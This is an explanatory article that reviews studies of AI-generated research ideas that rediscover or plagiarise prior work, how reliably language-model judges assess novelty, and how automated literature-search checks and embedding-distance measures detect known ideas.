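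Twelve of the experts each named a topic they knew well, received five new proposals on it and scored three, for a total of 36. Two experts, one of whom was also among the twelve, scored 14 documents that were already public: the four machine proposals that Si and colleagues had sampled at random and printed in full, and ten showcase papers by The AI Scientist. The experts could count only papers available by April 2024, the model's training cutoff. They often spent more than an hour on one document.

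Whenever an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The final scores were as follows.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers, part for part | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A significant portion of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
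| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly novel | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 | 0 |

Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, have a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another six have such a score, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors to confirm it. Including them brings the share to 36%. The public documents did worse than the fresh ones. Of Si and colleagues' four proposals, Semantic Resonance received a 5 and another a 4. Of the ten AI Scientist papers, two received a 5 and one a 4. Source authors confirmed all five.

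Semantic Resonance therefore received 6 out of 10 for novelty from each of three reviewers and the highest possible score for copying from someone looking for a source. The reviewers were answering a different question and were not necessarily less expert. A reviewer judging whether an idea is new can reasonably stop when nothing comes to mind and a quick search finds nothing, while someone trying to find where it came from has a reason to keep searching, ignore the labels and compare the steps.

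### How much weight the 24% can bear

Gupta and Pruthi submitted their paper to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the reviews and their replies are public. Four reviewers gave it ratings from "resubmit next cycle" to "borderline award". Their most serious objection was that the experts never saw any human-written proposals. If experts asked to assume plagiarism would also find sources for 24% of human-written proposals, the figure would not be evidence of a problem specific to machines.

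In reply, Gupta and Pruthi offered a substitute based on existing peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. They used a language model to pick out complaints that amounted to a 4 or 5 on their scale, and found rates from 0.8% to 6.3%, depending on the conference. This is a weak comparison, because those reviewers were not told to look for sources. Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that ordinary reviewers miss sources, and that should apply to papers by people too. People who write full papers have also had months to find and cite earlier work, unlike someone writing a quick proposal. The four human proposals that Si and colleagues printed alongside the four machine ones would have been a better control. The experts could have searched for the sources of these proposals under the same instruction, though four would have been too few to settle anything.

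Reviewers also worried that experts who are told to expect plagiarism will see it where there is none. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to finding bugs in a program. People find more bugs if they assume some exist, and anyone can then confirm that a bug is real. But running a program can expose a bug, whereas deciding that two methods are the same takes judgement. The judges here were also the people whose work the AI had supposedly plagiarized.

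Gupta and Pruthi report that source authors lowered the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. Together with the table, these figures imply that the experts originally gave 24 documents a 4 or 5 and that source authors assessed 18 of them. The source authors lowered ten of those 18 scores, six of them to below 4, so a third of the accusations they checked did not hold up. If the six unanswered cases had gone the same way, about four would have held up, for a total of 16 documents, or 32%.

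One reviewer suggested mixing in some proposals known to be original, which would have shown how often the experts wrongly judge original work to be copied. Gupta and Pruthi answered that they would print the two proposals that had scored 1, but that would not measure this error rate, because nobody knew beforehand that those two were original.

The confirmed share also depends on which documents were chosen. In their replies, Gupta and Pruthi explain that Gupta read ten of the public documents in an exploratory phase and gave six of them a 4 or higher. These went into the final count after the source authors adjusted the scores, with Gupta as one of the 13 experts. Findings that help prompt a study are likely to be more dramatic than later ones. Without the 14 public documents, the confirmed share is 7 of 36, or 19%. Since each expert chose three proposals out of five, some may have picked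 proposals that seemed familiar. In the extreme case where none of the 24 unchosen proposals had a source, the share would be 7 of 60, or 12%.

Other weaknesses could make the figure too low. Only one expert read each fresh proposal, and a second might have known a paper that the first did not. Source authors checked only the high scores, so they could correct a false accusation but not catch a missed source. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a lower bound for this reason. That claim is too strong without a measured false-alarm rate, but the matches that source authors confirmed part by part are hard to dismiss. The study establishes that a system whose ideas had impressed expert reviewers was producing rediscoveries, and that those reviewers had missed at least one. It doesn't establish that machines rediscover known ideas more often than people do.

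The experts were also a convenience sample, recruited through Gupta and Pruthi's professional networks, and 40 of the 50 documents came from a single system. An ACL reviewer pointed out that this system retrieves papers before it writes, which may encourage similarity. Gupta and Pruthi replied that nearly all such systems do this, and that the prompt includes an instruction not to copy the papers or build on them. Even if the system did take an idea from a retrieved paper, that would also count as a rediscovery.

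### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but nobody seems to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The study with the closest aim is *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, in which Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) wanted to know whether multi-step systems avoid the problem. Six experts each rated five proposals, one from each of five systems. Systems based on Google's Co-Scientist and on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, and one that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17.

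Saraogi and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that well-designed systems plagiarise less, though they acknowledge that they did not replicate the earlier protocol. But their experts, like Si and colleagues' reviewers, rated how original the proposals seemed, so a proposal with a well-hidden source would also score high. The gap between the systems may be real, but it could reflect how hard each one's sources are to recognise.

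A small check in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) had a more pessimistic result. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without being told where they came from. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality, and the other from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The professor spent about five hours comparing them, preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the 30 machine ideas novel. The model was at a disadvantage because it had only a topic and a one-line request, with no literature search. "Novel" here also meant original enough for a leading conference, so an idea could be judged not novel even if it had no prior source.

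### Language models as judges

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so builders of idea-generating systems often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares ideas. The system may use the judge to choose which ideas to keep, and the judge's scores may also appear in the published results.

A model that judges finished papers well does not necessarily judge research ideas well. Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. They then used it to rank their system's ideas. It later agreed with the human reviewers' scores for the ideas in the study only 53.3% of the time, and the four other judges they tried did worse. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another, so the low agreement reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the weakness of the judge.

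Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a larger test with more consistent human scores, in *Is this Idea Novel?* It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper for technical and for empirical "novelty and significance". Schopf and Färber kept only papers on which the reviewers' scores differed by at most one point, then averaged the scores and converted them to grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The LLM judge receives this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gives a grade and a justification.

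All seven models did badly. The main measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 100 and shows how well a judge identifies the ideas in each grade, with all five grades counting equally. GPT-5 did best, with a score of 17.2, but a judge that picked grades at random would score between 18 and 19, given the mix of grades in the test. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with a grade of 1.

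The models were off by about one grade on average, and all of them did worse than a judge that answered 3 every time, which would be off by 0.86 of a grade. Such a judge would come close because most of the ideas have middling grades. The size of the models' errors is therefore less reassuring than Schopf and Färber suggest.

### Good reasons, poor verdicts

GPT-5's justifications were much better than its grades. They covered about 90% of what reviewers had said was already known in an idea and 86% of what reviewers had said was new, and they almost never contained a claim that the supplied papers or the idea did not support. A researcher reading one would probably trust the grade attached to it.

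Nearly every paper has some familiar parts and some new ones, so a reviewer who lists them correctly must still decide how much each one matters to the grade. Two reviewers could both accept the remark "this method builds the same kind of graph as earlier work, but uses a larger model to compare the answers" and still grade the paper differently. A reviewer who thinks the graph is the whole idea would give it a 2, and one who thinks the comparison is the hard part would give it a 4.

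The models also made more points than the reviewers. For every known element that reviewers mentioned, GPT-5 added more than one that they had not. Schopf and Färber suggest that a person needs only one or two well-chosen arguments, while a model tends to give a comprehensive answer, perhaps to satisfy the user. This is especially harmful for rediscoveries, because one earlier paper with the same method makes an idea old, however many small differences there are. A judge that weighs this paper against six differences in detail will give the idea a score in the middle of the scale.

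Part of the gap between reasons and grades comes from how Schopf and Färber measured them. They count the model's arguments that match something the reviewers said, and divide by the number of arguments the reviewers made. If the reviewers gave two reasons and the model states the first in two different ways, it scores 100%. The 90% is therefore probably too high. The grades may also be unfairly hard to predict, because the reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, and were scoring significance as well as novelty, while the models saw only a summary of the idea.

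The rating scale is another obstacle, because a model's grades aren't calibrated to how strict ICLR reviewers are. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, averaged the ratings of several newer models and used examples with known grades to learn how to convert the average into a reviewer's grade. This did about as well on RINoBench as a specialised method that uses a model's internal activity. The ratings evidently contained information about novelty that the raw grades did not show.

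A more basic limitation of RINoBench is that it doesn't test whether models notice a missing source. The models failed at weighing the related papers it supplied, which were all papers that the idea's own authors had cited and tried to differ from. Schopf and Färber also removed ideas if the reviewers' arguments relied on a paper outside this list, because the models could not have known about it. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes cases in which a reviewer names an earlier paper that the authors had missed.

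### The answer depends on the question

More recent judges are better but unreliable in a different way, because their performance depends on the wording of their instructions. Sternlicht and colleagues tested six models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or clearly disputed. With the standard instructions, the judges' macro F1 for classifying individual ideas as novel or not ranged from about 61 to 81. The team then tried small changes that any engineer might make. Removing a warning against crediting trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by almost 7.

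Comparisons between two ideas were even less stable. Telling a judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs. At least one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong, so these reversals are a problem even for someone who distrusts the reviewers' opinions. Neither giving the judges five related abstracts nor letting them reason for longer helped much overall.

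LLM judges may also overrate machine-written ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions written by models with those pursued in real papers. LLM judges consistently rated the generated questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. Sinhahajari and colleagues call this effect a "novelty mirage". The judges often overlooked that a question was narrow or close to its source material, unless the prompt told them to check for this.

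Zyskind found the opposite error in the newest models, which understated how new a question was. The test used 40 questions from papers that appeared after the models' training, with those papers excluded from the search results. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said that 98% of the questions had not been studied, but it said so plainly only 8% of the time when a user asked in the ordinary way. It usually said that the question was open but that earlier work had answered most of it. The other five systems did the same to a lesser degree. Across 22 models, the gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers tended to be larger in the more capable ones.

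A closely related paper seems to cause much of this. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper in the supplied list with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. So a current model won't necessarily rate an old idea as new, and if it is given a similar paper, it may make a new idea sound old. The same models were much clearer about questions that had been studied. When they had the paper that answered the question, 88–100% of their ordinary answers said plainly that it had been studied.

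The wording of the request strongly affects whether reviewers recognize a known idea. Zyskind compared models' novelty scores with their estimates of the probability that someone had already studied the question. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probability estimates separated studied questions from open ones at 0.84, while the novelty scores reached only 0.52. Human experts also found more known ideas when Gupta and Pruthi asked them for a source than when Si and colleagues asked them for a rating.

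Zyskind's questions were short and in plain language, so an earlier study is relatively easy to find. A long proposal with invented names for its parts is harder to check, because the judge can compare it with the right paper only if a search finds that paper first.

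## Searching the literature for a prior source

Most systems that generate research ideas check them against Semantic Scholar before anyone spends money on experiments. An automatic check can cost a few cents per proposal, while an expert may need more than an hour. In tests on known ideas, however, language models often failed to find a prior source, although they usually recognised it when given it.

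### The usual check

Si and colleagues' system uses a typical check, which compares each proposal with ten papers and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same. According to Gupta and Pruthi, a language model finds those papers by reading the proposal and writing a query for Semantic Scholar, then reading the results and writing another. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if it has collected 100 papers. It then scores the papers for relevance, keeps the top ten and compares the proposal with them one at a time.

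The check removes only about 1% of proposals. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, 36 fresh proposals had all passed the check, but the earlier papers' authors confirmed a match for 7 of them. If those 36 were typical, every 100 proposals would include about 20 rediscoveries, and the check would catch at most one. Three of the seven blended several papers, so a check that compares a proposal with one paper at a time could reasonably miss them. Counting only the other four, the check would still catch no more than one rediscovery in twelve.

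The model writes its queries in the proposal's vocabulary, which is part of the problem. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* that a keyword search can easily miss an important paper that doesn't contain the exact keyword. That may be how "Semantic Resonance" passed the check.

The AI Scientist has a looser version. For up to ten rounds, its model writes one query, receives up to ten papers with their abstracts, and either decides whether the idea is novel or searches again. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the system for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas as examples, and the system, running on GPT-4o, generated ten more. The check classified all twelve as novel.

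At least four of the twelve ideas were already known. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a model. Stochastic gradient descent makes many small corrections to the model, each calculated from a batch of examples, and micro-batching divides the batches into smaller pieces. Another idea was to vary the size of the corrections during training. Beel and colleagues had supplied that one themselves, knowing it wasn't new. They concede that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems even where the technique is old. They also say that the check had occasionally rejected ideas in earlier trials.

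Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching. That fits most of their examples but not the other idea they supplied, "e-fold cross-validation". Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The e-fold version chooses the number of repetitions as it goes, to save energy. Several published papers use that exact name and are listed on Semantic Scholar, so a keyword search for it would have found them. The check still passed the idea, and the paper the system then wrote about it cited none of those papers. Either the model never searched for the name, or it retrieved the papers and did not treat them as a match.

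More searching does not always find the prior source. Gupta and Pruthi note that The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite in its "DualDiff" paper and missed the earlier paper with the identical gate.

### Finding the source and recognising it

To find out which part of the check fails, Gupta and Pruthi needed proposals with known sources. They chose 40 papers on each of 12 topics and had GPT-4o turn each one into a *disguised copy*, a new-looking proposal like the one it wrote from the LongRecipe paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this. They then had both models look for plagiarism in the 480 copies, with different amounts of help. The table shows the share of copies each model caught.

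| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the copies.

A check has to find the source and then recognise it, so its *catch rate*, the share of known ideas that it rejects, is roughly the product of the two success rates. Claude recognised 88.8% of the sources it was given and caught 51.3% of the copies when it had to search, which suggests that its searches found the source about 58% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 77%. Perfect recognition would raise Claude's catch rate from 51% to 58%, while perfect search would raise it to 89%. This is why Gupta and Pruthi call retrieval the bottleneck.

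Real rediscoveries are probably harder to catch than these copies. Gupta and Pruthi took the 480 papers from the idea-generating system's own Semantic Scholar searches, so every source was in the database and at least one query could find it. Some copies also kept telltale details. When the check caught the copy of the LongRecipe paper, Claude's explanation relied heavily on figures that GPT-4o had failed to remove. But Gupta and Pruthi allowed only five rounds of searching and 50 papers, half the usual limits, so a full search might have found somewhat more.

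They also tried two existing tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, on 36 of the copies, three per topic, and neither caught any. Turnitin is a commercial service that universities use to find matching text. OpenScholar is an academic search system that holds embeddings of 237 million passages from 45 million open-access papers. It also did badly on the real cases, although embeddings should handle rewording better than text matching does. For the documents with a confirmed score of 4 or 5, its four or five suggestions included the true source only once.

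Yet Gupta and Pruthi recommended OpenScholar to their experts as "sometimes quite useful" and suggested using a summary of the proposed method as the query. A tool that catches nothing by itself may still help a person looking for a source, who can try several summaries and follow up a promising result.

A clean result from a plagiarism detector is therefore very weak evidence that an idea is new. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an archive where AI agents post papers and read one another's. They first ran the abstracts of the best-performing papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found no plagiarism. When they inspected the papers, they found mostly variations on existing algorithms. The top method, "Simultaneous Divergence Averaging", resembles self-consistency and several other published ways of combining a model's answers, though Schmidgall and Moor think its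 details may be new.

### Adding new ideas to the test

All 480 proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's test were copies, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A useful check also needs a low *false-alarm rate*, the share of new ideas it wrongly rejects. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of copies caught and the false-alarm rate for several existing checks and one of their own.

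They started from papers that a leading machine learning conference had singled out in 2026, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each one at four levels:

- It changes "we did" to "we propose" and keeps nearly everything else.
- It paraphrases the whole text in different vocabulary.
- It gives the work a new motivation, reorders the contributions and drops the method's name.
- It starts from a different problem, rearranges everything and replaces exact figures with vague ones, so that a hurried reader would think the idea was unrelated.

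The last level removes the kind of detail that revealed the LongRecipe copy. For the two hardest levels, a model-based check also confirmed that the core idea remained.

Instead of searching Semantic Scholar, the checks used a small fixed collection for each copy, made up of its source and up to 19 related older papers. The final set had 380 copies of 95 papers. Liu and colleagues ran every check on each copy twice, once with the source in the collection and once without it. A good check should reject the copy when the source is there and pass it when the source is removed, because nothing left in the collection contains the idea.

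To collect new ideas, Liu and colleagues had Claude generate 3,000 proposals from the abstracts of 30 recent papers. For each paper, they gathered related work from before March 2026 and papers from after that date that cited it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then looked for proposals that had no contributions appearing in the older papers and at least one appearing in the newer ones. They used 400 of these as ideas that researchers later published, though sometimes only in part.

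### Checking claim by claim

Liu and colleagues' own check, CLAIMNOV, breaks a proposal into its separate contributions. It has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the proposal's claims, usually two or three, and labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource such as a dataset, or a result. It has already done this for every paper in the collection.
2. **Retrieve.** For each claim, the program uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier claims of the same type, taking at most one from each paper.
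3. **Rate.** A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The program converts a rating *r* to a number between 0 and 1, *e* = (*r* − 1)/4.
4. **Aggregate.** The program combines these numbers into a coverage score for each claim, and then into a novelty score for the proposal.
5. **Decide.** A stronger model reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the matching papers' abstracts. It rejects the proposal if one earlier paper does substantially the same thing, and names that paper.

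In the fourth step, the program sorts the matches from strongest to weakest and gives each one half the weight of the one before. The coverage *a* of a claim is

*a* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The novelty score *N* is 1 minus the weighted average coverage of all the claims:

*N* = 1 − (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

The weight *w* is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource. Liu and colleagues chose these weights to suit AI research and say that other fields may need different ones.

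Suppose someone proposes the paragraph-shuffling test for guesswork again. The proposal makes two claims: the method itself, and a result, that the test predicts errors better than the model's stated confidence does. To keep the sums short, take only three matches for each claim. The closest earlier claims to the method have ratings of 5, 3 and 2, because the 2016 paper covers it completely and two others are loosely related. These convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the method's coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625)/1.75 = 0.75. All three matches for the result have a rating of 2, so its coverage is 0.25. The novelty score is

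*N* = 1 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25)/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.55

The method is entirely old, but the score is close to the middle of the scale because the weaker matches dilute the perfect one and the claimed result counts for more than the method. Liu and colleagues found no good cut-off on this kind of score for separating old claims from new ones, so a model makes the final decision. Its input shows which paper covers the method, with that paper's rating of 5.

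One of their own cases, a heavily disguised copy of a paper on training models by trial and error, had a similar score of 0.52. The final model rejected it because one earlier paper covered three of its four claims with a rating of 4. The same proposal passed when that paper was removed from the collection.

### How the checks compare

Liu and colleagues ran the existing checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The table includes two systems not discussed earlier. CoI-Agent develops ideas from chains of related papers and rejects an idea only if it is nearly identical to an earlier one. AutoResearchClaw's check uses no language model and measures only shared keywords and title similarity.

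| Check | Copies rejected with source present (of 380) | Correct source named | Copies rejected with source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 379 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 292 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 362 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 366 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy but also rejected nearly everything else. A system that relied on it would have discarded 384 of the 400 ideas that researchers later published, at least in part.

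The AI Scientist's check also rejected every copy, but in 88 cases it did not name the true source, although it was allowed to name up to three papers. Some of these rejections may have been unrelated to the source, because the check rejects an idea by default if the model hasn't decided after ten rounds. When Shahid and colleagues tried the same instructions on 32 ideas, the model reached no decision on 18 of them.

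The keyword check caught most of the lightly edited copies and none of the others. The level of disguise had little effect on the checks that used a language model. Even at the hardest level, CoI-Agent caught 93% of copies and CLAIMNOV caught 92%.

CLAIMNOV's lead over CoI-Agent is too small to be statistically reliable, because the ideas came from only a few dozen papers and 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms involved ideas from a single paper. Breaking a proposal into claims may not be essential for spotting a copy, since a strict enough question about the whole proposal worked about as well.

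The difference is clearer for proposals that are partly old. Liu and colleagues took 100 of the later-published ideas and added one contribution from an earlier paper to each. A check should pass these, since most good papers build on earlier work. CLAIMNOV passed 91, CoI-Agent passed 76, and Si and colleagues' check passed none. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed CLAIMNOV to reject a proposal if an earlier paper seemed to establish its central claim. It then caught all 380 copies, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 57%.

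CLAIMNOV was worse at identifying which part was old, and ranked the borrowed paper first for only 25 of the 100. Its final question also concerns one paper at a time, so a proposal that joined two known methods and added nothing would probably pass.

### Copies are easier than real rediscoveries

The false-alarm rates depend on which ideas a model labelled as new. Human annotators checked 45 of the 400 later-published ideas and decided that 17 of them were already in the older papers. Adjusted for how Liu and colleagues chose the sample, these results suggest that about 60% of the 400 were new, so some of the "false alarms" were correct rejections. Si and colleagues' check still performed poorly, rejecting 24 of the 28 ideas that the annotators confirmed as new. CLAIMNOV seems lenient, since it passed all 17 ideas that the annotators considered old.

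A larger set of generated ideas gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6 had matched some of the 3,000 proposals to an earlier paper that seemed to contain the whole idea. Liu and colleagues ran 407 matched proposals through CLAIMNOV, which rejected only 18%. The same final judge rejected 55% when it read the eight closest abstracts instead of the claim-by-claim ratings. Claude's matches are also unreliable as labels, since annotators agreed that the idea was old in only 9 of the 15 cases they checked. A version of CLAIMNOV rejected one of those nine. The judge with the abstracts rejected seven, along with three of the six that the annotators thought were new.

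These samples are small, but they matter more than the disguised copies for estimating how a check would perform in practice. Each disguised copy is a single paper rewritten with instructions to preserve every contribution, whereas an idea-generating system produces proposals that overlap with earlier work to different degrees. CLAIMNOV would probably catch a smaller share of these proposals than the 97% of copies it caught, perhaps much smaller.

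### Why one check rejects 1% in one place and 96% in another

Gupta and Pruthi found that a check with a live search caught 51% to 69% of copies, while most of the model-based checks in Liu and colleagues' study caught more than 95%. The main reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues made the search easy by giving their checks at most 20 papers to pick the source from. Even BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words shared with a query, put the source first for nearly all of the 347 copies they tested it on.

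Their results therefore show how well a model judges a source once the search has found it. The two studies agree fairly well on this, since Gupta and Pruthi's older models recognised 89% of the sources they were given. The 51% to 69% is a better guide to the whole task, including the search, though newer models may also write better queries.

Liu and colleagues enlarged some of the collections to about 200 papers. CLAIMNOV had caught 35 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, but it caught 28 in the larger collections, where CoI-Agent caught 35 of the same 40. Checking an idea against the open literature means looking for a source among hundreds of millions of papers.

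Si and colleagues' check gave stranger results, rejecting about 1% of proposals in its own system and 96% of the later-published ideas in this study. Both versions used the same rule, rejecting an idea if the judge found a single match. If the comparisons were independent, a 1% rejection rate over ten papers would mean that the judge found a match in about one in a thousand comparisons. Liu and colleagues' version compares each idea with five papers, so a 96% rejection rate would mean a match in almost half of comparisons.

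One change was to the papers the judge compared with each idea. In normal use, the model writes keyword queries to search all of Semantic Scholar, and many of the results may share only a topic with the proposal. Liu and colleagues generated each idea from one paper's abstract and filled the collection with papers that cite that paper or are cited by it. They also ranked papers by embeddings instead of searching by keyword. All five papers given to the judge were therefore likely to be closely related to the idea.

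The judge also changed, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6. Zyskind found that recent models tend to make a new question sound old when they are given a closely related paper, as they are in these collections. Shahid and colleagues also showed that the choice of model matters. Given the instructions from Si and colleagues' check and the same ten papers for each idea, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 78% of ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 56%.

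It isn't clear how much each change contributed, because nobody has run the old judge on the new collections or the new judge with the old search. The same two changes could explain why the AI Scientist's check passed all twelve of Beel and colleagues' ideas but rejected half of the later-published ones.

The share of ideas that pass a check is a poor measure of how many are new. A system's developers could report that 99% or 4% of its ideas passed, depending on which papers the judge saw and which model judged them. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs the catch rate and false-alarm rate for the same search and judge.

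### Better searches

If retrieval is the bottleneck, a better search should help more than a better judge. Shahid and colleagues built a check that collects papers in three ways. A model writes queries from the idea's keywords and from possible titles for a paper on it. The program also submits the whole idea to a search that compares it with passages of about 500 words, so it can find a match in the body of a paper. If the idea was based on particular papers, the program adds others similar to them.

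It then uses embeddings to cut this set to 100 papers, and a language model reorders those by the *facets* of an idea (its purpose, mechanism, evaluation method and field of application). Papers that match on every facet come first, then those that share the field and purpose, and then those that share only a purpose, a mechanism or an evaluation method. The top ten papers go to the judge.

For Semantic Resonance, the purpose would be to measure a model's uncertainty, and the mechanism would be to compare several answers to see how well they agree. Lin and colleagues' paper matches both. An ordinary relevance ranking might place it below a paper that uses the word "resonance" or covers uncertainty in general.

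Shahid and colleagues tested the check on 58 ideas that were not new, 45 of them from published papers. The full system correctly classified 52 as not novel. That number fell to 8 when the model ranked the papers by general relevance instead of by facets, to 6 with embeddings alone, and to 3 with only the top results of a keyword search.

The size of this gain is hard to explain. The top ten papers under the facet ranking and under the relevance ranking had eight in common on average, so the difference between 8 and 52 correct answers must come mostly from the other two papers or from the order. The two papers could explain it if they usually included the source. But because all 58 ideas were old, the test could not show how often the judge would wrongly reject a new idea. A ranking that puts more closely related papers at the top might also increase these errors, as seems to have happened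 with Si and colleagues' check.

Shahid and colleagues' preparatory work also shows how much a search can miss. Two of them judged the novelty of 51 ideas using the most relevant papers found by an earlier version of the search. These papers were often not enough, and in 17 cases the judges' wider knowledge of the field influenced the verdict. Agreement rose slightly when the team told the judges to rely only on the papers supplied, but an idea then counts as new if the search has missed its source. The team used examples from this work both to guide its check and to test it, so the test can't show whether the check misses the same sources.

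### What the indexes leave out

No ranking method can find a text that is not in the database. Semantic Scholar indexes academic papers, and OpenScholar's own collection contains only open-access ones. Several kinds of prior source are likely to escape both:

- **Theses.** Many exist only in a university's own repository, and a chapter may contain a method that the author never published separately.
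- **Old papers.** Some survive only as scanned pages with no abstract, and their vocabulary may have gone out of use.
- **Papers in other languages.** A model that writes its queries in English will probably miss a paper whose title and abstract are in Russian or Chinese.
- **Forum and blog posts.** Researchers in some fields, including AI safety, often publish ideas this way and never turn them into papers.
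- **Unpublished notes.** Lecture handouts, rejected grant applications and emails may never reach any public index.

Even when a paper is in the database, most of these checks read only its title and abstract. If the idea is in an appendix, the judge may see the right paper and miss the match.

These gaps matter more for language models than for human authors. A researcher who searches the same databases as the check will mostly borrow from papers the check can find, but a language model may have picked up an idea from a forum thread or old lecture notes that Semantic Scholar does not list. Searching the web as well would find some of these sources, and Google's Co-Scientist already does this when it reviews a hypothesis in depth.

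Nobody seems to have measured how often a check fails because the source is missing from the index. Gupta and Pruthi took their 480 sources from Semantic Scholar, and Liu and colleagues added theirs to the collections by hand, so neither catch rate covers sources outside the index. Finding out whether a model's idea came from such a source would require searching the training data itself.

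## Measuring distance from the literature and from the training data

A novelty check accepts or rejects an idea, and the result depends on the search and on how strict the judge is. Other methods measure how far an idea lies from existing texts without deciding whether it is novel. Most use the *cosine distance* between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and increases with the angle between them. Once the embeddings exist, a program can compare thousands of ideas with little computation and get the same results every time.

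### How crowded an idea's surroundings are

The simplest measure is the average distance from an idea to the few papers closest to it. But papers in some fields resemble one another more than papers in others, so a distance of 0.3 may be large in one field and small in another. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, deal with this by comparing an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Their algorithm, Relative Neighbor Density, uses embeddings of about 25 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints, and has three steps:

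1. Find the 50 papers closest to the idea and average their distances from it: *D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₅₀)/50.
2. Take the 100 papers closest to the idea and calculate *D* for each of them in the same way, from its own 50 closest papers.
3. Score the idea by the percentage of those 100 papers whose *D* is no larger than its own.

Despite the algorithm's name, *D* is a distance, so a large *D* means sparse surroundings. An idea scores 100 if none of its neighbours have sparser surroundings, and close to 0 if nearly all of them do.

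This small example uses three distances instead of 50 and five neighbours instead of 100. An idea lies 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 from its three closest papers, so its *D* is 0.25. Its five neighbours have *D* values of 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.31. Four of the five are no larger than 0.25, so the idea's score is 80. In a field where every distance was twice as large, the idea's *D* would be 0.50 but its score would still be 80.

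To test the algorithm without paying experts, Wang and colleagues took the labels from publication records. In computer science, the "novel" papers were 80 from the NeurIPS 2024 conference whose originality the programme chairs had praised, and the "non-novel" papers were 99 of the conference's most cited older ones. They built a medical set in the same way from the journal *Nature Medicine*, and a mixed set from the new medical papers and the old computer science papers. The table shows three methods' *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Guessing gives 0.5.

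| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five closest earlier abstracts | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
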